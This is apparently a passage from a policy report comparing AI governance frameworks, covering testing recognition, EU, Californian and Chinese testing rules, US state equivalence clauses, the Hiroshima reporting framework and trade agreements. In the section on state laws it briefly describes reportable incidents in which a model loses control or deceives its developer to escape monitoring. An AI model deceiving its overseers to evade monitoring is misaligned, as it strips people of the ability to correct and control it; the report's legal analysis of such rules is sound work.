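An authority that cannot repeat a test has to trust the tester. Accreditation could help, because an independent body would check that a laboratory had the skills and equipment for a particular kind of test, and authorities abroad could rely on that check. ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors of management systems, so meeting it does not show that a laboratory can find weaknesses in a chatbot. Costa Rica's proposed "pathways" to mutual recognition of testing would need a more specific standard.

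Parts of such a scheme are taking shape outside government. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers who work inside AI companies. It says that AI companies should not own or govern the testers or tie their pay to their findings, and that testers should keep editorial control and disclose their methods and the access they had. These conditions protect testers' independence but do not ensure their skill, which matters just as much to a foreign authority.

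Membership of the network does not prove competence either. Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in the three joint exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysis. They found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. The records do not show whether either institute lacked the ability or had agreed to a different role. An authority that wanted to rely on their tests would need other evidence of their competence.

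### How quickly results go out of date

A more basic objection is that AI models change too fast for recognition to be useful. A developer may release another version before a foreign authority has finished examining the test report. The joint exercises give this objection some support. The network announced the language exercise's findings in February 2025 but did not publish the full report until June. The pilot's mathematics and reading tests were probably already too easy to distinguish between leading models when the institutes used them.

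Test results may not hold even for the same version of a model. The July guide warns that companies hosting the same model may run it in ways that give it materially different capabilities, and that a host can change its set-up later. Attackers also improve, so a chatbot that resisted 95% of known attacks in March may resist a much smaller share in September even if it has not changed.

The objection is stronger against recognising individual results than against recognising testers and methods, which change more slowly. If the EU trusted a Singaporean laboratory to carry out a defined test, the laboratory could repeat it on each new version of a model without further negotiation. Results for models with public weights also last longer, because anyone can still run the exact version that the institute tested. Even then, both sides would have to replace tests that had become too easy and agree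 on which changes to a product required a new test.

### Changing mandates

The network's new name reflects a narrower emphasis. Its members now describe their work as strengthening the science of evaluation so that businesses and governments can adopt AI with confidence. The narrower emphasis may make cooperation easier, since countries can agree on how to count errors even when they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which each government still decides for itself.

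The United States has changed its approach more than most countries. Its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and did not take part in the agent exercise that July. The centre remains a member of the network, and American work is still important to the other members. The agent exercise used the centre's version of one hacking benchmark, and the July 2026 guide draws heavily on a draft from NIST, the centre's parent agency. The centre has also written a paper with the UK institute on analysing test logs.

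The White House has become more involved in American AI testing. In August 2026 it completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Three months later, NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported that the US testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. This is limited evidence, because it comes from a single report by a regional Canadian outlet. If the report is right, other institutes can still use American methods, but they will have fewer American results to rely on and less chance to check them, unless the centre shares its work privately.

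## Do frameworks with matching steps require the same things?

Frameworks with matching steps often have different requirements. Two frameworks can both follow the OECD's four steps and still differ on which harms a company must look for, how much risk it may accept, and what happens if it accepts too much. Researchers who compared the AI rules of seven jurisdictions in 2024 found 74 distinct requirements, only three of which appeared in all seven. Shared steps can still save companies money, but the saving depends on where the requirements differ.

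### Shared process and shared requirement

Two frameworks share a process if a company following either one would take the same kinds of steps in roughly the same order. They share a requirement if the same piece of work would satisfy both.

Suppose two countries each tell the Singaporean firm to assess the risk of bias in its CV-screening program. The firm runs a large set of CVs through the program, which shortlists 30% of the men and 26% of the equally qualified women. Women are therefore about 87% as likely as men to be shortlisted. The two countries treat that result very differently.

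| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts | The firm's, such as lawsuits and lost sales | Job applicants' |
| What level is acceptable | The firm decides, and has chosen 80% | The regulator has set a minimum of 90% |
| Who checks | The firm's product manager | An independent assessor |
| What follows from failure | The firm records the problem and decides what to do | The firm may not sell the program until it fixes the problem |

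The firm passes in Country A and fails in Country B with the same program, CVs and arithmetic. An official mapping the frameworks would still be right to pair the two provisions, because both require the firm to assess the risk of bias.

Some of these differences create more work for the firm than others. If only the acceptable level differs, the firm can keep its measurement and compare it with another number. If Country B requires an independent assessor, the firm may have to pay for a second test even if the first was sound. A difference over whose harm counts can make the work useless abroad, since an estimate of the firm's legal costs is a poor measure of how many women lost a chance at a job. Harsher consequences for failure don't change the test, but they give the firm a stronger motive to find a favourable result, which is a reason for Country B to want an independent assessor.

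### Eleven rulebooks and 74 requirements

Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based tracker of digital laws, has compared AI rules at two levels of detail. *The Fabric of AI Governance* covers nine international frameworks and 84 AI laws and regulations in 19 jurisdictions. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) covers fewer texts in more detail.

For the 2024 project, researchers went through 11 rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States paragraph by paragraph. They tagged every provision with the requirement it imposed and assigned each requirement to one of the OECD's five AI principles (Fritz and Giardini, 2024, *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*). Because legal traditions use different words for the same thing, *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) gives provisions with similar functions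 the same label, so a difference in vocabulary alone should not be recorded as a difference in the rules.

The overlap was small. The 74 requirements appeared 744 times in total, but *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) reports that over a third of the requirements appeared in only one or two of the seven jurisdictions. The three that appeared in all seven concerned data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. Testing was not among them, so at least one jurisdiction had no testing requirement in the rulebooks studied.

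The researchers found that the rules diverged on three levels:

- **Priorities.** The EU devoted over 40% of the requirements in its AI Act to accountability, while China devoted over 30% of its requirements to fairness. Safety took up about 20% across the jurisdictions.
- **Choice of requirement.** To make AI more transparent, some governments gave people a right to information, some made companies publish it, and others required watermarks on AI-generated content.
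- **Content of the requirement.** Governments that all required watermarks applied them to different types of content.

The third kind of difference affects even the requirements that all seven jurisdictions share. To address discrimination, some governments gave people a right to contest a discriminatory output, while others prohibited discriminatory systems. Under the first rule, a woman the CV-screening program rejected could challenge the decision, and the firm would need staff to answer her. Under the second, the firm might have to withdraw the program. Counting both rules as "non-discrimination" makes the countries look more alike than they are.

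Other features of the study may exaggerate the differences. A list of 74 narrow requirements will produce fewer matches than a list of ten broad ones, and the count gives a minor filing duty the same weight as a ban. The study also mixed binding laws with guidance and unfinished bills. Its American texts were NIST's framework, a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The figures therefore describe what governments had written by 2024, not what companies had to do. They are good evidence that governments pursue shared principles by different means, but weaker evidence of the size of today's gap.

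### One safety principle, several kinds of duty

Under the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, AI systems should work properly and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. People should also be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The principle leaves each government to decide which risks are unreasonable and how to prevent them, so frameworks that follow it can require different things.

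Governments agreed easily at this level. China, the EU and the United States all joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. But Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, found that national rules put the principle into practice through a patchwork of requirements. They examined five in detail: system safety, data security, testing, prohibition, and a group made up of registration, authorisation and licensing. They also found differences between jurisdictions that had chosen the same requirement.

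These requirements place very different burdens on a company. Under a testing duty, it must produce results. Under a registration rule, it must give an authority some information, after which it can usually carry on. If it needs a licence, it must wait for permission, which the authority may refuse. Under a prohibition, good test results may not help at all. A company with an excellent safety file could therefore have nothing more to do in one country, have to register or wait for a licence in another, and be unable to sell its product in a third, although all of these governments could say they were applying Principle 1.4.

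The timing of the rules also matters. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classifies rules in the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil partly by whether they apply before or after the fact and by how governments enforce them. A duty to test before release and liability for harm afterwards can both give a company reason to test, but only the duty sets a deadline for the testing.

### Testing in the EU, California and China

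Testing is a useful duty to compare because nearly every framework recommends it in some form. The table compares three sets of rules for developers or providers of general-purpose or generative AI. The EU column describes the code of practice that developers of the most capable models can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The California column describes SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026. The Chinese column combines the government's 2023 measures on generative AI services with a 2024 technical document that China made a national standard in 2025.

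| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Whose harm, and what kind | Society's, from weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Death or injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from such weapons, certain autonomous crimes and cyberattacks, or loss of control | The state's and individuals', including banned political content, discrimination and violations of privacy |
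| What level is acceptable | The company decides in advance | The company decides in its published framework | At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable |
| Who checks | The company, usually with outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office receives reports | The company, which publishes a report with each release | The company or an assessor it hires; regulators then review the filing |
| What follows from failure | The company must reduce the risk before going ahead | The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework | The company cannot complete the filing it needs to launch |

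The rules differ even on which models they cover. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. China's rules apply based on the service a company offers, so they could cover a company with a much smaller model.

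According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, California requires developers to publish a framework, publish a report with each model, report on internal use every three months, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. These duties mostly concern disclosure. A developer must say how it assesses catastrophic risk and then do what it said, but the state does not set the test.

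The European code is stricter about the order of decisions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the estimate with measurable tiers they defined earlier. Defining the tiers in advance stops a developer from relaxing its standard when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. But each developer still chooses its own standard, so two companies could find the same level of risk and reach opposite decisions about release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that signatories must decide whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development and before deployment.

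China's 2024 document sets numerical thresholds for test results. A provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, draw at least 1,000 at random, and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These thresholds make the result easier to predict than under the European code, but what counts as "acceptable" depends heavily on Chinese rules about political speech, so test results on that subject would be almost useless to a developer in California.

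The European and Californian lists of dangers, by contrast, overlap a good deal. A developer that tests whether its model helps people build biological weapons could report much the same findings in both places, even though the two jurisdictions require it to do different things with them. Whether a developer can reuse its findings therefore depends more on whether two governments worry about the same harm than on whether both require "testing".

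The Singaporean firm, which builds its chatbot on another company's model, would probably fall outside both the European code and the Californian law. In the EU, it would face a separate testing duty for high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed AI Act including testing requirement for "high-risk AI systems* records that this duty is part of the Act's requirement for a risk management system. The Act requires providers to test against measures and thresholds that they define beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, observed that the requirements for high-risk systems are deliberately open-ended and leave the provider to judge the level of risk. One jurisdiction can thus have two testing duties that cover different companies and different harms, and a table with a single tick for "EU, testing" would hide this.

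### Documentation rules too vague to conflict

A comparison can find no conflict between frameworks without showing that they agree. Howell and Ifayemi's study for the Partnership on AI examined documentation for foundation models, the information that developers record for regulators, other companies or the public. Common forms are the model card, which describes a model and its test results, and the datasheet, which describes the data used to develop it. Howell and Ifayemi found that the American, European, British and multilateral frameworks all treated documentation as important, and that there were no significant interoperability problems between them yet.

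This was because the frameworks specified little about the documents' format or content. If one framework requires "appropriate information about training data" and another "a description of data sources", almost any datasheet will satisfy both. But if one regulator asks for a list of the largest sources and another for the share of personal data, the company needs two documents or a longer one. Howell and Ifayemi expected inconsistencies to appear as governments added detail, and saw the EU as the most important case. The EU added detail in July 2025 by including a standard documentation form in its code of practice for general-purpose models.

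This means vague frameworks will tend to look more interoperable than precise ones. A government could improve its apparent compatibility with others by deleting detail, although companies would then know less about what it required of them. The most useful time to align two frameworks is before either side has filled in the detail, because neither has to give anything up.

Howell and Ifayemi recommended starting with the thresholds that decide which models a framework covers. If two governments regulate different models, aligning their forms will not help a developer that only one of them covers. They also wanted common forms for model cards and datasheets, and particularly prioritized detailed guidance on datasets. They warned that progress would be hard while experts disagreed about how best to manage the risks, because a common form has to require specific information.

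### What mapping tools can detect

Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) reports a discussion of three newer tools meant to show how the growing number of frameworks fit together. A "stack" sorts governance instruments into layers, a "map" shows the wider landscape of instruments and institutions, and "anchors and hooks" identifies foundational documents that others can organise around. Participants thought the OECD's AI principles and its definition of an AI system were among the closest things to a universal anchor.

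These tools can help a company or official find the relevant documents and see which ones draw on the same source. They are less suited to showing whether two documents require the same thing. The OECD's principles are a good common reference point because they are broad, and the 2024 study shows how differently governments apply them. Two national laws may both be linked to Principle 1.4 even though one requires a test and the other a licence.

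Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out other gaps in the stack and the map. They most often asked for both to be kept up to date, since the landscape can shift within a week. For example, Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's bulletin for the single month of August, covered changes to the EU's AI Act, a South Korean bill to amend the AI Basic Act and new Singaporean guidelines on chatbots, among other developments. Participants also wanted the tools to cover heavily regulated sectors such as health care and finance, where a general AI framework may be only a small part of what a company has to follow. They also noted that an institution's role can change. A safety institute that begins by studying future risks may later enforce rules, which would change the answer to "who checks" even if the framework's text stayed the same.

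Digital Policy Alert's own tool, CLaiRK, compares the content of the rules more directly. It uses the researchers' tags to find corresponding passages in different rulebooks and highlights differences in wording. A lawyer could use it to see that one country requires a licence where another requires a test. But because it compares legal texts, it cannot show how strictly an inspector applies a term such as "acceptable risk".

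Brookings also distinguishes interoperability from compatibility. It considers compatibility the more accurate goal for organisations and laws, meaning that different rules can coexist and preserve policy differences. It warns that confusing the two could lead people to treat contested political choices as technical necessities. Country B's minimum of 90% is one such political choice.

Participants disagreed about whether technical standards should include human rights requirements. One argued that standards are strong because they are not political, and that making them political would erode agreement between countries. Others replied that standards must still take human rights and constitutional commitments into account. Leaving rights out makes a standard easier to share, but each country then has to decide for itself whose harm counts, so requirements still differ in national law.

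### What a shared process still saves

The shared steps are still useful because companies face a very large number of documents. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* cites datasets with over 600 voluntary AI governance programmes and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. If most of them follow a similar order, a company can run one process, keep one set of records and add what each framework demands, rather than needing a separate team for each.

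The saving probably matters most to medium-sized firms. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that large organisations can afford staff for each jurisdiction, while mid-sized ones must limit where they operate or risk breaking a rule. Fritz and Giardini similarly warn in ProMarket that firms may avoid whole markets because of the complexity. If so, divergence also harms people in those markets.

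Some participants in the Brookings discussion suggested that mapping a national framework to NIST's framework, the G7 code and ISO/IEC 42001 would show firms that complying with one largely satisfies the others. This is plausible for those three documents, which mostly describe how an organisation should manage risk and set no common standard that its products must meet. It is much less plausible for China's 90% threshold or a licensing rule. Participants also thought the frameworks diverged mostly in language and infrastructure, not in goals. Digital Policy Alert's findings support the view about goals, but even after the researchers adjusted for language, over a third of the requirements appeared in only one or two jurisdictions.

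In the invented example, the firm needs a description of the program, a set of CVs, software to run the test and a record of the results in both countries. If it has kept these in good order for Country A, Country B's assessor can start from them. The assessor may want to repeat the test, but the firm does not have to collect the CVs again. The firm could save work mainly on preparation and record-keeping, and less on the steps closer to a verdict.

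The firm could also design for Country B first. If it improves the program until women are at least 90% as likely as men to reach the shortlist, it will also meet the 80% limit it set for itself in Country A. It would still have to estimate its legal and commercial risks in Country A, and that country's law would determine whether the assessor's report had any official weight.

This approach works when one rule is a stricter version of another, but not when the rules conflict. A chatbot that refuses enough political questions to pass in China may frustrate users elsewhere, so a company that wants to sell in both places may have to maintain two versions and test each one. It could use the same staff, software and filing system for both, but it couldn't reuse the test results.

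## When does compliance with one regime legally count under another?

Compliance with one AI regime counts under another only if the second regime's law gives it that effect, and few AI laws do. Under laws in California, New York and Illinois, developers of advanced models could meet some state duties by following a federal standard, but no state appears to have accepted one yet. The EU gives legal effect to certain European standards and could authorise foreign assessment bodies by agreement, though it does not seem to have made such an agreement for AI. A Texas law comes closest to recognising voluntary frameworks wherever they were written, but only as a defence for a company already accused of a violation.

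### Three state laws with an equivalence clause

The clauses are in California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538*. The New York and Illinois laws share California's revenue threshold and its main duties, including the duty to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

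*States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the clauses work in much the same way. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the state's conditions. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal document, and the state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it follows that document.

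| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency, after consulting the Attorney General |
| Must it designate a federal standard? | No, it "may" | No, it "may" | Yes, it "shall" |
| What the federal standard needs | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting, and the aim of assessing, detecting or mitigating catastrophic risk | The same | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting and independent audits, and an equivalent approach to catastrophic risk |
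| What a developer may skip | The state's incident reporting rules | The same, but it must send the state copies of its federal reports | Any duty in the act that the federal standard matches |
| State deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

In California and New York, a developer that chose the federal route would keep all its other duties, such as publishing its framework and model reports, so its workload would fall only slightly. Illinois offers more relief but requires more of a federal standard. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the standard must match the state's duties on risk assessment and third-party audits as well as on incidents.

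The Illinois act treats a developer as compliant with the whole act "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets this as compliance with only the state requirements that correspond to federal ones. On that reading, a developer would still have to file the state's annual disclosure statement and pay the fee, unless a federal rule included similar requirements.

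### How close is "substantially equivalent"?

California and New York do not define "substantially equivalent", so their agencies will have considerable discretion. Suppose a new federal rule required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within ten days. California could accept it easily, because ten days is stricter than its own 15-day deadline. New York and Illinois would have difficulty calling ten days equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, New York could accept the rule, but Illinois could not until the federal government also required independent audits.

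The comparison covers the types of incidents reported as well as the deadline. A federal rule that covered stolen models and cyberattacks but not deception by a model would omit a type of incident that must be reported in California and New York. An agency would have to decide whether that gap was substantial.

The condition on catastrophic risk is much looser in California and New York than in Illinois. The first two states only require a federal document to be "intended" to assess, detect or mitigate the risk, so a weak document with the right purpose could pass. Illinois requires the document to serve that purpose in ways substantially equivalent to its own act. The stricter condition makes sense because the Illinois clause can relieve a developer of more duties.

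California and New York must revoke a designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions, and Illinois must update its website. This lets the states respond if a later administration weakens the federal standard, but developers cannot be sure how long complying with the federal document will count under state law.

A developer that takes the federal route is still subject to state law. In all three states, a developer that declares it will follow a designated federal standard and then fails to do so violates state law, even if the standard is guidance that is voluntary at the federal level. The developer can withdraw its declaration, after which the ordinary state rules apply again.

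### Could the White House's minimum standards qualify?

No state appears to have designated a federal standard. In September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step for the agencies. New York and Illinois have had little reason to hurry. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, enforcement in New York starts on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect on the same day, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes. Illinois has also directed its agency to designate at least one federal standard but set no deadline. If no federal standard meets all the conditions, the agency cannot lawfully designate one.

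The most obvious candidate is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

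- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

As described, the standards due in January almost certainly could not qualify, because they are not a federal document. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes them as "minimum internal standards for internal controls" that the signatories committed to having in place, so six companies could adopt six different sets. Their voluntary status would not disqualify them, since all three states can accept guidance documents.

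The accord's content also falls short, because all three states require equivalent incident reporting and none of the December commitments concerns reporting incidents to a government. The external auditors bring the accord somewhat closer to Illinois law, but Illinois requires audits of a developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

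The federal government could remove these obstacles by publishing a guidance document with reporting deadlines and audit requirements. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force. A state agency would struggle to show that a federal document was equivalent to its own law if developers and courts could not read it. But the administration declined to release the voluntary framework for evaluating models that it completed in August, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called "baffling" (Fortune, 2026).

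Congress could also supply a standard. *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, an alert from another law firm, Shumaker, lists the federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 whose duties vary with a developer's size. But Shumaker warns that federal bills could override state requirements as well as add to them. If Congress overrode the state laws, developers would follow only the federal rules, and states could no longer judge whether those rules were good enough.

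According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, a December 2025 executive order created a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge, and the Justice Department set up a task force the next month to bring the cases. Morrison Foerster suggests that the equivalence clauses may help states defend their laws. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress did not say so, often because the two conflict. A state law that accepts compliance with equivalent federal rules creates less conflict. An equivalence clause would offer no protection if Congress expressly overrode the state law.

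### An Illinois bill that would have accepted the EU's code

All three laws recognize only federal rules. A different bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have given legal effect to foreign rules. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, five months before the governor signed the act described above.

The bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on the model. A developer with a protocol substantially similar to the one in the bill would have met the publication conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 (codes of practice) of the EU's AI Act. An agreement with a federal agency to evaluate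 its models would have had the same effect.

This is a rare example of one-sided equivalence, since the EU would not have had to agree or offer anything in return. The bill's terms were also generous, because the developer had only to agree to be bound by the European requirements and did not have to prove that it had followed them.

The bill would also have accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. It did not name an agency to decide which frameworks qualified, so developers might have had to wait for a court to decide. Under the law Illinois did pass, an agency decides in advance and publishes its decision, but the equivalence clause covers only federal standards.

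### When voluntary standards gain legal effect

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management framework. No agency has to designate the framework first, but a company may not learn whether it complied well enough until the state has accused it of a violation.

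The Texan defence gives the 2025 mapping between AI Verify and NIST's profile a practical use. A company could use the mapping to find evidence in its AI Verify records that it substantially complied with the profile. The mapping only pairs provisions, so the company would still have to show what it had done. It could also argue that AI Verify is itself an internationally recognised framework. That argument is plausible, but nothing Singapore and the United States announced in 2023 would require a Texan court to accept it.

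Voluntary standards can also become enforceable when a developer promises to follow them. The California and New York laws require a large developer to explain in its published framework how it incorporates national and international standards. Following NIST's framework does not by itself satisfy either law. But if a developer commits in its published framework to following particular NIST guidance and then does not, the state can seek a penalty for failure to comply with the developer's own framework.

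Both states are more flexible about documents than about standards. They let a developer include the information required for each new model in a larger document, such as a model card, so one public document can serve several jurisdictions if it contains everything each requires. This provision does not depend on any federal standard, and it may save more work than the equivalence clauses for a developer that already publishes detailed model cards.

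### European standards and foreign assessors

Article 40 of the EU's AI Act creates a presumption of conformity, the strongest legal effect that any provision discussed here gives to standards. The presumption covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, but only standards from the three European standards bodies can qualify. An authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence that the system falls short.

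A provider in Singapore can benefit from the presumption as easily as one in France, because it depends on the standard. Work from outside Europe can also influence the standards themselves, since under Article 40 the people who write them should take account of existing international standards that are consistent with EU values and rights. But an ISO standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create the presumption until the Commission cites its European version.

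A mapping to NIST's framework or AI Verify therefore gives a provider no presumption of conformity under Article 40. It can still help, because harmonised standards are optional. A provider that does not use them must describe in its technical documentation how it has met each requirement and list the other standards it applied. The firm with the CV-screening program could include its AI Verify results in that documentation, and a mapping could help it decide where they belong. The authority would then judge those results on their merits.

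Some high-risk systems need approval from a "notified body", an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Under Article 39, a body in a country outside the EU can do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the EU's requirements for competence and independence, or equivalent ones. The body would apply EU rules, so the EU would be recognising foreign assessors but not foreign law.

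The EU does not appear to have concluded any such agreements for the AI Act, although the Act's preamble encourages the Commission to pursue them. The EU's existing recognition agreements with countries such as Japan and Australia cover listed types of product, and AI is not one of them. A new agreement would do little for providers that assess their own conformity, such as the CV-screening firm. It would matter mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

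There is some time left to negotiate, as these dates show:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Rules on notified bodies, including Article 39 | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

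Providers of general-purpose models may rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not bring a presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It could offer the framework it published under Californian law as part of its evidence. The Commission could reject that framework, and accepting one provider's framework would not oblige it to accept another's.

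### What a Hiroshima report is worth

The OECD runs the Hiroshima Process questionnaire, usually called the HAIP reporting framework, and publishes the answers. Companies describe how they identify and reduce risks, secure their models, handle incidents, and label AI-generated content. They also describe their safety research and their work on global problems such as climate change. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged at launch to take part, and about 20 organisations filed reports in the first round.

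Version 2.0, from May 2026, is shorter and meant to be easier for small firms. It also covers more of the industry, including companies that build applications on other developers' models and companies that use AI systems. The software company Salesforce was among the first to report and contributed to the new version. Goldman (2026), its head of ethical AI use, argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that different national definitions of risk and transparency cause problems for companies and that a common framework is critical. The problem is real, though Salesforce has an obvious interest in reporting once for many markets.

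The best evidence on how HAIP relates to European law is *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), a mapping by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. It reports that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the HAIP questionnaire refer to requirements covered by the AI Act or the code of practice, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with the European requirements. Together, these figures imply that only about 46% of all HAIP questions align even partly with EU requirements. The figures do not separate strong matches from partial ones.

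The 80% overlap is a share of HAIP's questions, not of the EU's requirements, so it does not show how much of the AI Act a company would have covered by answering the questionnaire. Ségerie and Salter therefore recommend starting with the AI Act. A company that has prepared evidence for the Act can reuse much of it in a HAIP report, and the report also lets the company present its practices to an audience outside Europe.

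A company reporting under HAIP describes its practices, whereas a company that signs the safety chapter of the European code commits itself to assessing risks before release and acting on the results. HAIP reports are public, while much of the detail reported under the code goes to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data in a set format. HAIP's questions on global problems have little to do with the AI Act.

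A HAIP report does not fulfil any of these legal duties. The AI Act does not recognise HAIP as a means of compliance, and the OECD has no power to grant that status. The OECD does not certify that a company's practices are adequate, so a regulator that accepted the report would be relying on the company's own account. Commission officials can read the report for background, but they can still ask for the documents the Act requires.

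A voluntary report can, however, create legal risk. California and New York forbid developers of advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Neither state limits this rule to documents filed under its own law. A developer that exaggerated its safety measures in a HAIP report could break California law, even though an accurate report would not satisfy any of that law's requirements.

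### AI clauses in trade agreements

In the AI clauses of digital trade agreements, governments mostly promise effort rather than recognition, even though binding treaties about removing barriers between markets seem a natural place to promise recognition. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined later. Under its AI article, the parties "endeavour to promote" ethical and governance frameworks for AI, and take internationally recognised principles into consideration when they adopt them. They also recognise the benefits of aligning these frameworks internationally.

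The digital agreement between the UK and Singapore is more specific. The two governments agree to endeavour to use risk-based regulation that draws on industry-led standards, and to have regard to technological interoperability. A government could breach a duty to endeavour by making no attempt, but the breach would be hard to prove. Neither agreement requires a regulator to accept a foreign test, certificate or risk assessment for AI. The digital trade agreement that the EU and Singapore signed in May 2025 does not either, although they could have used it to begin work on Article 39.

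Some trade agreements contain firm obligations that affect AI, but these limit what a government may demand. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, generally forbids each country from requiring access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling software there. Regulators may still require access for a specific investigation or inspection. A company can use this rule to resist certain checks, but not to make one country's check count in another.

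### What each instrument recognises

The table shows the position in December 2026. "Binding" refers to whether an authority must give effect to the outside work once the conditions are met.

| Instrument | What it recognises | Who decides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Federal standards, for incident reporting | State emergency services office | Yes, after designation; none apparent |
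| New York's RAISE Act | Federal standards, for incident reporting | Office in the state's financial regulator | Yes, after designation; none apparent |
| Illinois act | Federal standards, for matching duties | State agency | Yes, after designation; none apparent |
| Texas act | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | Ultimately a court | Yes, as a defence |
| AI Act, Article 40 | European harmonised standards | European Commission | Yes, as a presumption that authorities can rebut |
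| AI Act, Article 39 | Foreign assessment bodies applying EU rules | The EU and the other country, by agreement | It would be, but no agreement is apparent |
| EU code of practice | A signatory's adherence, as a way to demonstrate compliance | European Commission | Partly; it brings no presumption |
| White House accord | Nothing | Not applicable | No |
| NIST and AI Verify mappings | Nothing | Not applicable | No |
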